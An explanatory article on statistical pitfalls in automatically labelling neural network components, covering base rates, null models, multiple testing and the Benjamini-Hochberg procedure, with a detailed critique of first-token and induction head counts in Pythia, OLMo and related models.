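# Base Rates and Null Models for Automated Labels of Neural Network Components

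## What a component label claims and how often it would appear by chance

A neural network is a long chain of numerical operations whose adjustable settings, called weights, are learned from data. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that studies what the parts of such a network do. A modern language model has far too many parts for people to inspect one at a time, so researchers use software for the initial inspection. A program examines every part of a given kind and can produce thousands of labels, such as "copies repeated text" or "responds to legal language". Each part that gets its own label is a *component*. A label's usefulness depends on how many components receive it and how many would receive it if the function it names were absent.

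### Heads, neurons and latents

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a list of numbers for each token, and updates those lists layer by layer. Each layer has several *attention heads*, which do part of this updating. At every position in the text, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over that position and the earlier ones, then brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) illustrates the best-known specialised kind, the induction head, with the phrase "vintage cars". When "vintage" appears a second time, an induction head puts its weight on the word that followed it the first time (*prefix matching*), and so raises the probability that "cars" comes next (*copying*).

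A *neuron* is a single unit in a layer that outputs one number per token, its activation. Neurons are hard to label because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this to superposition, the usual explanation, in which networks compress many features into overlapping directions in the space of activations.

The main attempt to get around this is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses SAEs in which fewer than 60 units are non-zero at any one time, although the largest dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, has about 131,000 units. Each unit, called a *latent*, has an activation on every token,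 like a neuron, and a direction that it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Latents tend to be easier to describe than neurons, but they may not match human concepts. An SAE may split one concept over several latents or merge related concepts into one, so a label can be right about the latent but wrong about where the network represents the concept.

### Scores and written descriptions

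The older way to label a component is with a *detector*, a rule that computes a score for each component and assigns the label when the score passes a threshold. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used a typical detector for induction heads. They fed each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. At every token of the second copy, they measured the head's attention weight on the token that had followed that token's first occurrence. They averaged the result over 1,000 such sequences to get an induction score between 0 and 1. Random tokens are a sensible choice because in ordinary text a head could attend to the right token for reasons unrelated to repetition.

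The score measures prefix matching but not copying, so it covers less than the label "induction head" suggests. Crosbie and Shutova, who used a similar score, acknowledge in a footnote that they in effect mean "behavioral induction heads", and that only a study of the mechanism could verify a true induction head.

The newer method is to have a language model write the label. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 texts on which a neuron was active and had it propose a short description of what they had in common. Paulo and colleagues built an open pipeline that does the same for SAE latents. It records activations over 10 million tokens of text, shows an explainer model 40 excerpts on which the latent is active, and passes the description to a scorer model along with other texts. Writing the descriptions costs about $200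 per million latents, which partly explains why there are now so many of them.

The scorer produces an *explanation score*, which measures how well the description predicts when the component is active. There are three common scoring tasks. In *simulation*, the scorer reads the description and predicts how active the component is on each token. In *detection*, it reads whole texts and picks out those on which the component is active. In *fuzzing*, it receives texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

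Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, give the scores expected from guessing. Simulation scores are correlations between predicted and actual activations, so chance is 0. For detection, they report the probability that a randomly chosen active text ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one, so chance is 0.5. Both baselines assume a scorer who knows nothing, so they don't show how well a good scorer would do on a component that has no learned function.

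A written description becomes a label in the same sense as "induction head" once someone sets a threshold on its explanation score. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's announcement of the work by Bills and colleagues, released descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 and used a threshold of 0.8. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about a third of one percent, scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly.

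A description can score highly without making clear what the label claims. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a 2023 audit of the GPT-4 descriptions, distinguishes two readings. On the observational reading, the neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to the concept. On the causal reading, the neuron carries the concept in the network's computation, so changing the neuron changes what the network does with the concept. The observational reading is easier to satisfy, but the descriptions did badly even on that one. Among the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4's own scores ranked as well explained, the audit found a precision of 0.64, meaning that the neuron was active 64% of the time when the description implied it should be. When the audit tested the causal reading, it found little or no effect.

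### Base rate and null rate

The *base rate* of a label is the share of all examined components that receive it. The *null rate* is the share that receive it when the same detector runs on a *null model*, a comparison system or dataset built so that the claimed function is absent but other properties are unchanged. One option is a network with random weights, which *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used for SAE latents. Another is to keep the trained network and change the target. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) did this by recomputing the induction score of heads with 500 randomly drawn positions in place of the correct one.

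A high null rate is a reason to doubt that a label is true, while a high base rate makes the label less informative. Suppose that 95% of the heads in a network receive some label and that the null rate is zero. Every one of the labels may well be true, but they do little to tell heads apart. In information theory, learning that a component carries a label with base rate *b* conveys −log₂ *b* bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A label with *b* = 0.95 therefore conveys 0.07 bits, while a label that 8 heads in 384 carry conveys 5.6 bits. Learning that a head lacks the 95% label would convey 4.3 bits, but hardly anyone publishes a list of heads that lack a label. High base rates do occur in practice. Xu's detector classifies at least 70% of heads in several models as "first-token" heads, meaning heads that put most of their weight on the first token of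 the text.

The opposite mistake is to treat a label's rarity as evidence that it is correct. A program that assigned the label "induction head" to eight heads at random would also produce a label worth 5.6 bits, but all of that information would be about the program's random choices. Only a comparison with the null rate gives evidence about whether components received the label for the stated reason. If 40% of components receive a label in the trained network and 38% receive it in the null model, then chance, or whatever else the null model preserves, could account for nearly all the labels.

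### An example with 384 heads

Pythia 410M and GPT-2 medium, two of the models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, have 384 attention heads each. In a hypothetical network of that size, 8 heads perform some function. A detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which makes it a good detector by the usual standards.

The 8 heads with the function yield 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 labels on average. The other 376 yield 0.05 × 376 = 18.8. So there are about 26 labels, of which 7 are true and 19 false, and a head that carries the label has the function with a probability of 7.2/26, or about 28%. In general, if a fraction π of components has the function, the detector finds a fraction *s* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, then

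share of labels that are true = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

The formula also shows that reducing wrong flags would help more than improving the hit rate. A detector that missed nothing (*s* = 1) would raise the share of true labels only from 28% to 30%, while cutting the wrong flags from 5% to 1% would raise it to 66%. The false labels all come from the 376 heads without the function, which outnumber the others 47 to 1, and a better hit rate doesn't reduce how many of them are flagged.

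A researcher who runs the detector sees 26 labels but can't tell from the list alone that 19 are false. The null rate gives an estimate of that number, because on a null model of the same size the detector would flag 5% of 384 heads, or 19.2 on average. That is 74% of the 26 labels, close to the true share of false labels, 72%. The researcher can therefore conclude that most of the 26 heads lack the function, but not which ones.

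The arithmetic is old and applies well beyond neural networks. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, works through a screening test for mild cognitive impairment that detects 80% of cases and correctly gives a negative result to 95% of healthy people. If 1% of 10,000 people have the condition, 80 people with it and 495 healthy people test positive, so 86% of the positive results are wrong. Colquhoun then applies the same calculation to experiments. If 10% of tested drugs work, and tests with the usual 5% significance threshold detect 80% of those, then 36% of the "significant" results are false. If half the drugs work, that share falls to 6%. The tests are equally good in both cases, but the proportion of real effects among the things tested is different. In a neural network, that proportion is normally unknown.

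### p-values and many tests

A detector that wrongly flags 5% of heads without the function has its threshold at a *p-value* of 0.05. The American Statistical Association informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than its observed value (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*). For a component, the summary is the detector's score and the specified model is the null model. If 3 out of 1,000 runs of the null model produce a score at least as high as a head's score, the head's p-value is about 0.003.

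The Association's statement warns against reading this as the probability that the head lacks the function. The calculation assumes that the head lacks the function and measures how unusual the score would then be. It doesn't account for how many heads have the function, which is why a 5% cutoff could leave 72% of the labels false in the example above.

The number of random comparisons limits how small a p-value can get. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether groups of neurons in image classifiers mattered more than expected by chance. They compared each group with 19 *matched controls*, which were random groups of the same size from the same layer. A group can rank no higher than first of 20, so its p-value cannot fall below 0.05. Hod and colleagues therefore pooled the ranks over a whole network before testing, so their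 result applies to the grouping method and not to any single group.

Multiple testing raises the chance of a false positive. If the function is absent, a single test with a cutoff of 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false positive. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is 64%. With 384, at least one is practically certain, and the expected number is 19. In a well-known neuroscience study from 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that didn't correct for the number of brain regions tested found regions that appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomised. It correlates the main directions of variation in each layer with whether a film review was positive or negative. Several passed the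 0.05 cutoff, even though the network had learned nothing.

The Association's statement accordingly asks researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, because reporting only the tests that pass makes the p-values "essentially uninterpretable". Papers on component labels can easily meet this request. If a paper presents three heads with p-values below 0.01, readers need to know whether it tested only those three or 384, because about four of 384 would pass by chance.

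### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The crudest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 384 heads, the threshold becomes 0.05/384, or about 0.00013. This keeps the chance of even one false label below 5%, but it misses many components that do have the function.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a different target, the *false discovery rate* (FDR), which is the expected share of false labels among all labels assigned. If *R* is the number of labels assigned and *V* is the number of those that are false, the FDR is the expected value of *V*/*R*, which counts as zero when there are no labels. One use they had in mind was screening, such as testing chemicals as potential drugs, where a few false leads are tolerable but too many would burden the follow-up experiments. The same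 is mostly true of component labels, since the next step is usually to remove the labelled components and see what stops working.

The procedure takes a target *q* and a list of *m* p-values, which it sorts from smallest to largest. It gives the p-value at rank *i* the limit (*i*/*m*) × *q*. It then finds the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below its limit, and labels every component up to and including that rank. The following table shows the result for ten invented p-values, one for each of ten heads, with *q* = 0.05.

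| Rank | p-value | Limit | At or below limit? | Label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.025 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.060 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.210 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.480 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.760 | 0.050 | no | no |

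The largest rank that meets its limit is 5, so five heads receive the label. They include the head at rank 3, which exceeds its own limit, because the rule labels every head up to the last one that meets its limit. An uncorrected cutoff of 0.05 would have labelled six heads, and Bonferroni's limit of 0.005 would have labelled one. Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their procedure with a trial of two heart-attack treatments, in which nine of the 15 outcomes had p-values below 0.05. Bonferroni keeps three of the nine, and their procedure keeps those three plus the reduction in deaths, which had a p-value of 0.0095.

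The sliding limit follows the same reasoning as the example of the 384 heads. If we test *m* components and label every one with a p-value up to some cut *a*, chance alone will produce at most about *am* false labels. If there are *r* labels in total, *am*/*r* is a conservative estimate of the share that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg prove that their procedure amounts to choosing the cut that gives the most labels while keeping this estimate at or below *q*. For the detector above, the estimate was 0.05 × 384/26, or 74%, so the procedure with a target of 5% would have required a much stricter cut.

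A strict cutoff requires many runs of the null model. For exactly 8 of 384 heads to pass at *q* = 0.05, the p-value at rank 8 must be at most 0.00104. If the null runs are separate for each head, each head needs at least 959 runs, even when every null score is far below the real one.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved the guarantee for independent tests, and the components of one network, which all process the same text, are not obviously independent. The guarantee also concerns an average over many repetitions, so a particular list can contain more false labels than *q* suggests. Some later methods instead estimate the error by adding decoys (knockoffs) to the real candidates and counting how many are accepted. The term "false discovery rate" has also been used in another sense. Colquhoun used it for the risk attached to a single test, and Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle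 & Ramchandra (2015)*, grants that this may have been a mistake. Corrections for multiple testing leave a single p-value unchanged, so they cannot remove that risk.

The more serious limit is the null model, because the procedure controls only the share of labels that the chosen null model could have produced. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that correcting for multiple testing should remove its weak correlations. It describes a harder problem with effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than a randomised network would give. A null model based on shuffled data would let these effects through at any *q*. No null model helps when the score measures something other than what the label names. For example, a researcher may find that a concept can be read off a layer's activations and report that the network uses the concept in its computation.

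### Fixed thresholds and top-k cuts

The discussion so far has assumed a detector with a fixed threshold, so the number of labels depends on the network. Many papers instead label the *k* highest-scoring components, or the top few percent. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads as the induction heads, which is about 8 heads in a model with 384. The same rule would also label about 8 heads in a network of the same size with random weights. The base rate and null rate are both 2% by construction, so there is no point in comparing them.

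The number of heads that pass a fixed threshold depends on the model. Crosbie and Shutova report that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B have a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or higher, but the count could have been zero or half the heads. A top-3% cut instead selects the highest-scoring heads, even if none of them matches prefixes strongly. For their ablation experiments, in which they disabled heads and measured the damage, Crosbie and Shutova switched to the top 1% and top 3% because they wanted sets of a known size to compare with equally many random heads from the same layers. Because the size of such a set is chosen in advance, it can't be used to estimate how many induction heads there are.

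Percentiles of the null scores work differently, despite the similar wording. Xu uses the 99th percentile of the scores at random positions as each model's noise floor. This fixes the null rate at 1% but lets the base rate vary, so it behaves like a fixed threshold and the resulting count is informative.

A top-*k* cut can also hide a correlation between two kinds of score. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task that a prompt demonstrates. In seven of their 12 models, the two top-2% sets had no head in common. Two unrelated sets of 8 heads drawn from 384 would share only 0.17 heads on average, so they would usually have no overlap by chance. But in most of the models, function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, well above a typical head and just below the cut. Yin and Steinhardt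 report both results and conclude that the sets are mostly distinct while the scores are correlated.

A top-*k* list can also be unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues scored the descriptions of SAE latents twice on the same body of text, changing only the random draw of example passages. For simulation and detection scores, the top ten or twenty latents from the two draws overlapped about as much as random picks would, or less. The average scores changed much less, so reporting only averages would not have revealed this instability.

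## A detector that labels most attention heads as first-token heads

In models with about a billion parameters, the fixed-threshold detector in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* labels more than half of all heads "first-token". Results from other detectors suggest that this is because most heads in these models put much of their attention weight on the first token, rather than because the threshold is too lenient. If so, the label is mostly correct but not very informative.

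### Six attention patterns and one ratio

Xu runs each model on 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contains a random token A followed by a random token B, then filler, and ends with a second A. At this last position, Xu measures the share of each head's attention weight that goes to the targets of six patterns.

| Pattern | Target |
|---|---|
| Induction | The B that followed the earlier A |
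| Duplicate-token | The earlier A |
| Previous-token | The position just before the current one |
| First-token | The first position in the sequence |
| Self | The current position |
| Local | The positions two to five places back |

Xu then divides the weight on each target by a baseline to get the head's *selectivity* for that pattern. In the printed formula, the baseline is an even share of attention. With *T* tokens and *k* target positions,

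selectivity = (weight on the target) / (1/(*T* − *k*)).

A head gets the label of the pattern for which its selectivity is highest, if that value exceeds 30. When choosing heads to ablate, Xu requires a selectivity of at least 50 for induction heads and 100 for previous-token heads.

The paper reports that at least 70% of attention heads are first-token heads in Pythia 410M and in three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture of experts that uses about a billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token. Elsewhere, the paper gives a share of 54% for Pythia 1B and 78% for OLMo 1B, the highest of any model. A companion study, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), reports 57.8% for Pythia 1B, 80.9% for OLMo 1B and 75.8% for OLMoE at the end of training. The 70% figure fits OLMo 1B and OLMoE but not Pythia 1B. At OLMo 1B's base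 rate of 80.9%, the label conveys 0.3 bits of information about a head.

The labels also depend somewhat on where in the sequence Xu measures attention. In a 124M-parameter model built like GPT-2, Xu repeated the classification at five positions. Of the 14 heads labelled "self" at the last position, 11 kept that label at every position, and seven of the nine previous-token heads kept theirs.

### How much attention earns the label

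With 256 tokens and one target, an even share is 1/255, or 0.4% of a head's attention. Thirty times that is 11.8%. A head can therefore spread 88% of its attention over other positions and still count as a first-token head, as long as none of the other five patterns has a higher ratio.

The printed formula also limits selectivity to 255, which a head reaches when it puts all its weight on one target. Yet Xu reports previous-token selectivities of 27,776 in the 124M model, 81,792 in Pythia 160M and about 98 million in Pythia 1B, so the reported numbers must come from a different baseline.

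The baseline is most likely the attention that the head actually gives to other positions. One of Xu's tables, for a small model trained to retrieve codewords, lists a measured baseline of 0.003 or 0.004 for each head, and the reported ratios match it. Xu also had to use higher numerical precision for early versions of Pythia 1B because the baseline became too small for the usual 16-bit format, which would not happen with a constant baseline of 1/255.

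If the baseline is the head's average weight on the other 255 positions, a head with a share *a* of its weight on the target has a selectivity of 255*a*/(1 − *a*), which has no upper limit. A selectivity of 27,776 corresponds to 99.1% of the head's attention and 81,792 to 99.7%, so a difference of 0.6 percentage points nearly triples the ratio. The choice of baseline matters much less near the threshold, where a selectivity of 30 requires 10.5% of the attention instead of 11.8%.

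The length of the text has a much larger effect. The next table shows the share of attention a head needs to reach a selectivity of 30.

| Tokens in the text | Printed formula | Measured baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 48% | 32% |
| 256 | 12% | 11% |
| 1,024 | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| 4,096 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

A head could get the label with less than 1% of its attention on the first token in a text of 4,096 tokens, while the printed formula would require all of its attention in a text of 31 tokens. A count of first-token heads at "30 times baseline" therefore means little without the text length.

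### Why most heads may attend to the first token

An *attention sink* is a token that attracts a lot of attention regardless of its content. The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. It does the least harm on a token from which the head brings in little information.

Gu, Pang and colleagues found evidence for this in Meta's Llama 3 8B (*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, 2024). The vectors that heads bring in from the first token are much smaller than those from other tokens, so attention placed there adds little to the output. Gu and colleagues also trained models of up to a billion parameters in which the attention weights did not have to add up to 1, and no sinks appeared.

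The first token also has no earlier tokens to attend to, so every head at that position puts all its weight on the token itself. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this restriction helps create the sink. They forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, and the share of heads with a sink at that token rose from 0.7% to 84% in Llama 2 7B and from zero to 47% in Pythia 1B. In Mistral 7B it rose only from 4% to 15%, so the restriction is probably not the whole cause in every model.

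If this account is right, a large majority of heads could plausibly be first-token heads, since most heads may have nothing relevant to bring in at most positions. A head with this label may still be active on other texts, so the label doesn't show that the head never does anything.

Xu's training study contains something close to a null run for the label. At the first saved version of Pythia 1B, when the weights were still almost random, Xu's detector labelled none of the 128 heads as first-token heads. It labelled 74 at the end of training, so the low threshold alone doesn't produce the majority. This is a weak null, though, because heads with random weights spread their attention widely and would fail almost any test for concentrated attention.

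The label also depends strongly on the layer. In all three models, the first two layers contained no first-token heads at any point in training. In OLMo 1B, 200 of the 208 heads in layers 2 to 14 (counting from 0) carried the label by the end of training. Someone who knows a head's layer can therefore guess this label almost perfectly in most of the network. The layer at which sinks begin varies between models. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that the sink in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B becomes prominent only after layer 7.

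### Sink rates in other models

Gu and colleagues identify sinks by a fixed share of attention instead of a ratio. They average a head's weight on the first token over all positions in a 64-token text, and count the head as having a sink there if the average exceeds 0.3. By this measure, 77% of heads in GPT-2 XL have a first-token sink, 92% in Llama 2 7B, 97% in Mistral 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best threshold, and chose 0.3 because it is fairly strict and less sensitive to text length than higher values.

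Kiya and colleagues varied the threshold and, as a null model, ran the same detector at other positions. The table shows the share of heads that pass the threshold on 64-token texts, without the special start token that some models normally place before a text.

| Model | First token, 0.2 | First token, 0.3 | First token, 0.4 | First token, 0.5 | 16th token, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | 93% | 92% | 88% | 0.7% |
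| Llama 3.2 3B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 81% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 87% | 82% | 74% | 61% | 0% |
| Pythia 1B | 74% | 73% | 69% | 57% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 3% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 3.7% |

In four of the five models, most heads pass even when the threshold is half of their attention, while almost none pass when the same test is applied to the 16th token. Most heads in those models therefore do have the attention pattern that the detector looks for. The null model rules out that they would focus equally often on any fixed position, but it can't show what they contribute to the model's output.

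In Pythia 1B, the model Xu studied, Kiya and colleagues find a sink in 73% of heads at a threshold of 0.3. Xu's detector uses a looser threshold of 0.12 but labels only 54% to 58% of heads as first-token heads, so the low threshold can't be the main reason for the high count. Xu's figure may be lower because Xu uses random tokens, which reduced the sink rate in all four models that Gu and colleagues tested, for example from 97% to 75% in Mistral 7B. It may also be lower because Xu's detector gives each head only one label, so a head with a sink can be labelled "self" or "previous-token" instead.

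The label is also imprecise for Mistral 7B, where most "first-token heads" would be better described as start-token heads. With the start token in place, 98% of the model's heads have a sink on the first position, compared with 3% without it. When Kiya and colleagues swapped the start token with the 16th token, 64% of heads had a sink at the start token's new position and only 17% at the first. In Llama 2 7B, the first position and the displaced start token were each sinks for most heads, so neither name would be complete.

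Sinks are also common in much larger models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.8 on the Llama 3.1 family and finds more sinks in the larger models than in the smallest. The largest model has 405 billion parameters and 16,128 heads. But *House of Cards* (2024) finds no sink in the early layers of Google's Gemma 2 when it averages over heads; attention there goes mostly to nearby tokens. Individual heads may still have sinks that the average hides.

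A fixed share doesn't remove the dependence on text length either. Longer texts make it harder to reach, whereas they make Xu's threshold easier to reach. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of 1 at the first position, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on. Over 16 tokens this averages 0.21, which passes a threshold of 0.2 even though the head has no preference for the first token. Over 64 tokens the average is 0.07. Kiya and colleagues saw this effect with texts that repeat a single token. In Llama 2 7B, 96% of heads passed the 0.2 threshold when the text had 16 tokens, and none did when it had 32.

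### Induction heads hidden by the single best label

Xu's detector keeps only the pattern with the highest selectivity ratio, so its label omits anything else a head does. Head 14 in layer 11 of Pythia 410M has a ratio of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction. If the baseline is the average over the other 254 positions, these ratios correspond to about 43% and 19% of the head's attention. The detector labels it a first-token head, but disabling it halved the model's accuracy on the induction test, so the label doesn't mean that a head contributes nothing.

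The loss is greatest in models with many sinks. Xu first ranks heads by how many directions their outputs span across the 2,000 sequences, summed over training. A head that brings in the same information from every sequence ranks low. Among the 80 highest-ranked heads in Pythia 410M, the best-label rule labeled 20 as first-token heads and only one as an induction head.

The remedy is to screen every head for one function at a time and ignore its other scores. When Xu did this for induction in Pythia 410M, 11 of the 384 heads had a selectivity of at least 50, but only three of those 11 ranked in the top 30. Disabling three induction heads, including some for which induction was only the second-best pattern, reduced accuracy from 3.7% to 0.85%. Disabling the eight with a selectivity of at least 100 reduced it to 0.1%, and disabling all 11 reduced it to zero.

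Xu notes that a screen used alone would have a multiple-testing problem when it tries many patterns, and proposes using the ranking to narrow the search first. The one-function screen tests every head without that ranking, so its results need a null rate.

One-function screens can also mislabel attention sinks as heads that perform the target function. Xu (2026) applied such a screen in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* to prompts that state where two people live and then ask about one of them. First-token heads were among the top candidates. A likely reason is that each prompt begins with one of the names, so a sink on the first token looks like attention to a person.

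### A null for the induction score

Xu computes the null for the induction score by moving the target to 500 random positions per model, excluding special positions such as the first. The noise floor is the 99th percentile of the null scores.

If 1% of heads without the function exceed that floor, dividing 1% by the share of all heads that exceed it gives a rough false discovery rate. The head counts below follow from Xu's percentages.

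| Model | Heads above the floor | Expected by chance | Rough FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 26 of 144 (18.1%) | 1.4 | 5.5% |
| Pythia 410M | 71 of 384 (18.5%) | 3.8 | 5.4% |
| Pythia 1B | 33 of 128 (25.8%) | 1.3 | 3.9% |
| OLMo 1B | 12 of 256 (4.7%) | 2.6 | 21% |
| OLMoE | 70 of 256 (27.3%) | 2.6 | 3.7% |

About one in five of the heads that pass in OLMo 1B could have passed by chance, compared with about one in 20 or fewer in the other models. Xu suggests that the differences among the three larger models track how many first-token heads they have. This pattern is hard to see in the figures, because a large majority of heads are first-token heads in both OLMo 1B and OLMoE, yet the two models are at opposite ends of the range.

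These estimates assume, among other things, that the random targets give each head a fair chance of a high score. The 1% is an average over the model, and a few very focused heads may produce most of the high null scores. The expected number of false labels could then be right even if a particular head's risk of a false label is much higher or lower than 1%.

The test also assumes that the real target, B, differs from a random one only in its role in induction, but B is also next to an earlier copy of the current token. A duplicate-token head that attends to the earlier A could pass if it also puts a little weight on B. In Pythia 1B, the floor is a selectivity of 1.98, so about 0.8% of attention would be enough. Random positions near the earlier A would be a better control for this.

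The estimates also assume that the 99th percentile is reliable, and the evidence for this is fairly good. In the training study, Xu measured the percentile at five points in the training of Pythia 1B and found values between 1.45 and 2.08. The maximum null score was far less stable, ranging from 7 to 768.

The more important limitation is that the null calibrates a threshold of about 2, while Xu's induction heads are defined by a threshold of 50. At the end of training, the highest null score in Pythia 1B was 482, compared with 182 for the highest real induction score, so some random targets also pass 50. The share of null scores above 50 must be below 1%, but 1% of Pythia 1B's 128 heads is 1.3 heads, and only three heads pass. Up to 43% of those labels could therefore be false. In OLMo 1B, where three of 256 heads pass, up to 85% could be false. The true rates are probably much lower, but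 showing that would require the actual share of null scores above 50.

### Are 17% to 19% of heads specialised?

Xu also reports that 17% to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work regardless of model size. As evidence, Xu takes the heads ranked highest by output variety in each model and counts how many receive one of the six labels.

| Model | Labelled heads among those examined | Share of all heads examined | Share of all heads labelled |
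|---|---|---|---|
| 124M model | 28 of 30 | 20.8% (30 of 144) | 19.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 27 of 30 | 20.8% (30 of 144) | 18.8% |
| Pythia 410M | 65 of 80 | 20.8% (80 of 384) | 16.9% |

The number of heads examined largely determines the result. Xu examined only the top-ranked 20.8% of heads in each model, so the reported share of specialised heads could not have exceeded 20.8%, even if every head were specialised. If Xu had examined the top 40%, the share could have been twice as high. The counts do show that between 81% and 93% of the top-ranked heads have a label.

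The claim also conflicts with the first-token majority. If 70% of the heads in Pythia 410M are first-token heads, then at least 70% have one of the six labels, not 16.9%. Leaving out first-token heads as unspecialised wouldn't explain the 16.9%, because 20 of the 65 labelled heads are first-token heads, and without them the share falls to 11.7%. Xu also describes the range of model sizes as eightfold, but the three models in the table run from 124 to 410 million parameters, a factor of 3.3.

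The first of Xu's two replies is that the ranking has a natural bend at 16% to 21% of heads in each model, after which scores fall more slowly. This is better evidence than the matched cuts, because the bend could have been anywhere. But the bend reflects how varied the heads' outputs are, not how many heads have an identifiable function.

The second reply is that the null procedure gives 18.1% for Pythia 160M and 18.5% for Pythia 410M without being tuned to that range. But the similar percentages don't confirm each other, because the two procedures measure different properties. The first counts top-ranked heads with any of six patterns at a selectivity above 30, and the second counts heads with an induction score above a floor of about 2. In Pythia 410M, the first procedure finds only one head whose best pattern is induction, while the second finds 71 heads above the floor.

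The second procedure also gives 25.8% for Pythia 1B, a model from the same family trained on the same data. Xu accepts that the share is not universal and limits the claim to models of the same family and similar scale. Two Pythia models fall inside the range and one falls outside it, so even that narrower claim has little support.

### Disabling the induction heads

The stronger evidence for the induction labels comes from ablation. Xu disabled all heads with an induction selectivity of at least 50, measured how often the model still predicted B, and repeated the test with a matched control.

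| Model | Heads disabled | Accuracy before | After disabling induction heads | After disabling matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

The result is clear for Pythia 1B. The OLMo 1B result rests on only 20 correct answers out of 2,000 sequences (1%). Disabling the induction heads reduced that number to one, and disabling the matched heads raised it to 44. In OLMoE, disabling the matched heads did most of the damage that disabling the induction heads did, reducing the number of correct answers from 96 to 26. Xu's explanation is that the layers involved contain many other heads that help with induction. A test on ordinary web text supports the OLMoE label more strongly, because disabling the four induction heads affected accuracy 7.5 times as much as disabling matched heads.

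Xu also varied the threshold from 2 to 100. In Pythia 1B, lowering it to 30 adds three heads and reduces accuracy to 0.05%, and lowering it to 10 selects 11 heads and reduces accuracy to zero. In OLMo 1B, the two heads above 100 account for almost the whole effect. In OLMoE, thresholds of 30 and 50 select the same four heads. These results show that a threshold of 50 misses little of what the models need for this task, but not that every selected head is needed. Lowering the threshold can only add heads, and disabling more heads will tend to reduce accuracy even if some of them are irrelevant.

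Disabling heads one at a time is more informative. Xu did this for six top-ranked heads in the 124M model. Accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points for each of the three induction heads and by at most 1 point for each of the three previous-token heads.

However, previous-token heads matter to induction as a group. In the standard account, they record at each position which token came before it, so an induction head can find the position whose preceding token matches the current one. Disabling eight or nine of these heads reduced accuracy to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and to 0.3% in OLMoE. The comparison with matched heads is doubtful because the control accuracies are identical to those in the induction test for all three models, even though the previous-token sets are at least twice as large. Xu probably reused the earlier controls.

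A single random control can also be misleading. When Xu disabled a random set of heads matched to the 11 heads with selectivity above 10 in Pythia 1B, accuracy rose from 4% to 36%. With eight more random sets, accuracy averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28%. Xu couldn't find a consistent explanation and recommends using at least five random sets whenever a control has a large or unexpected effect.

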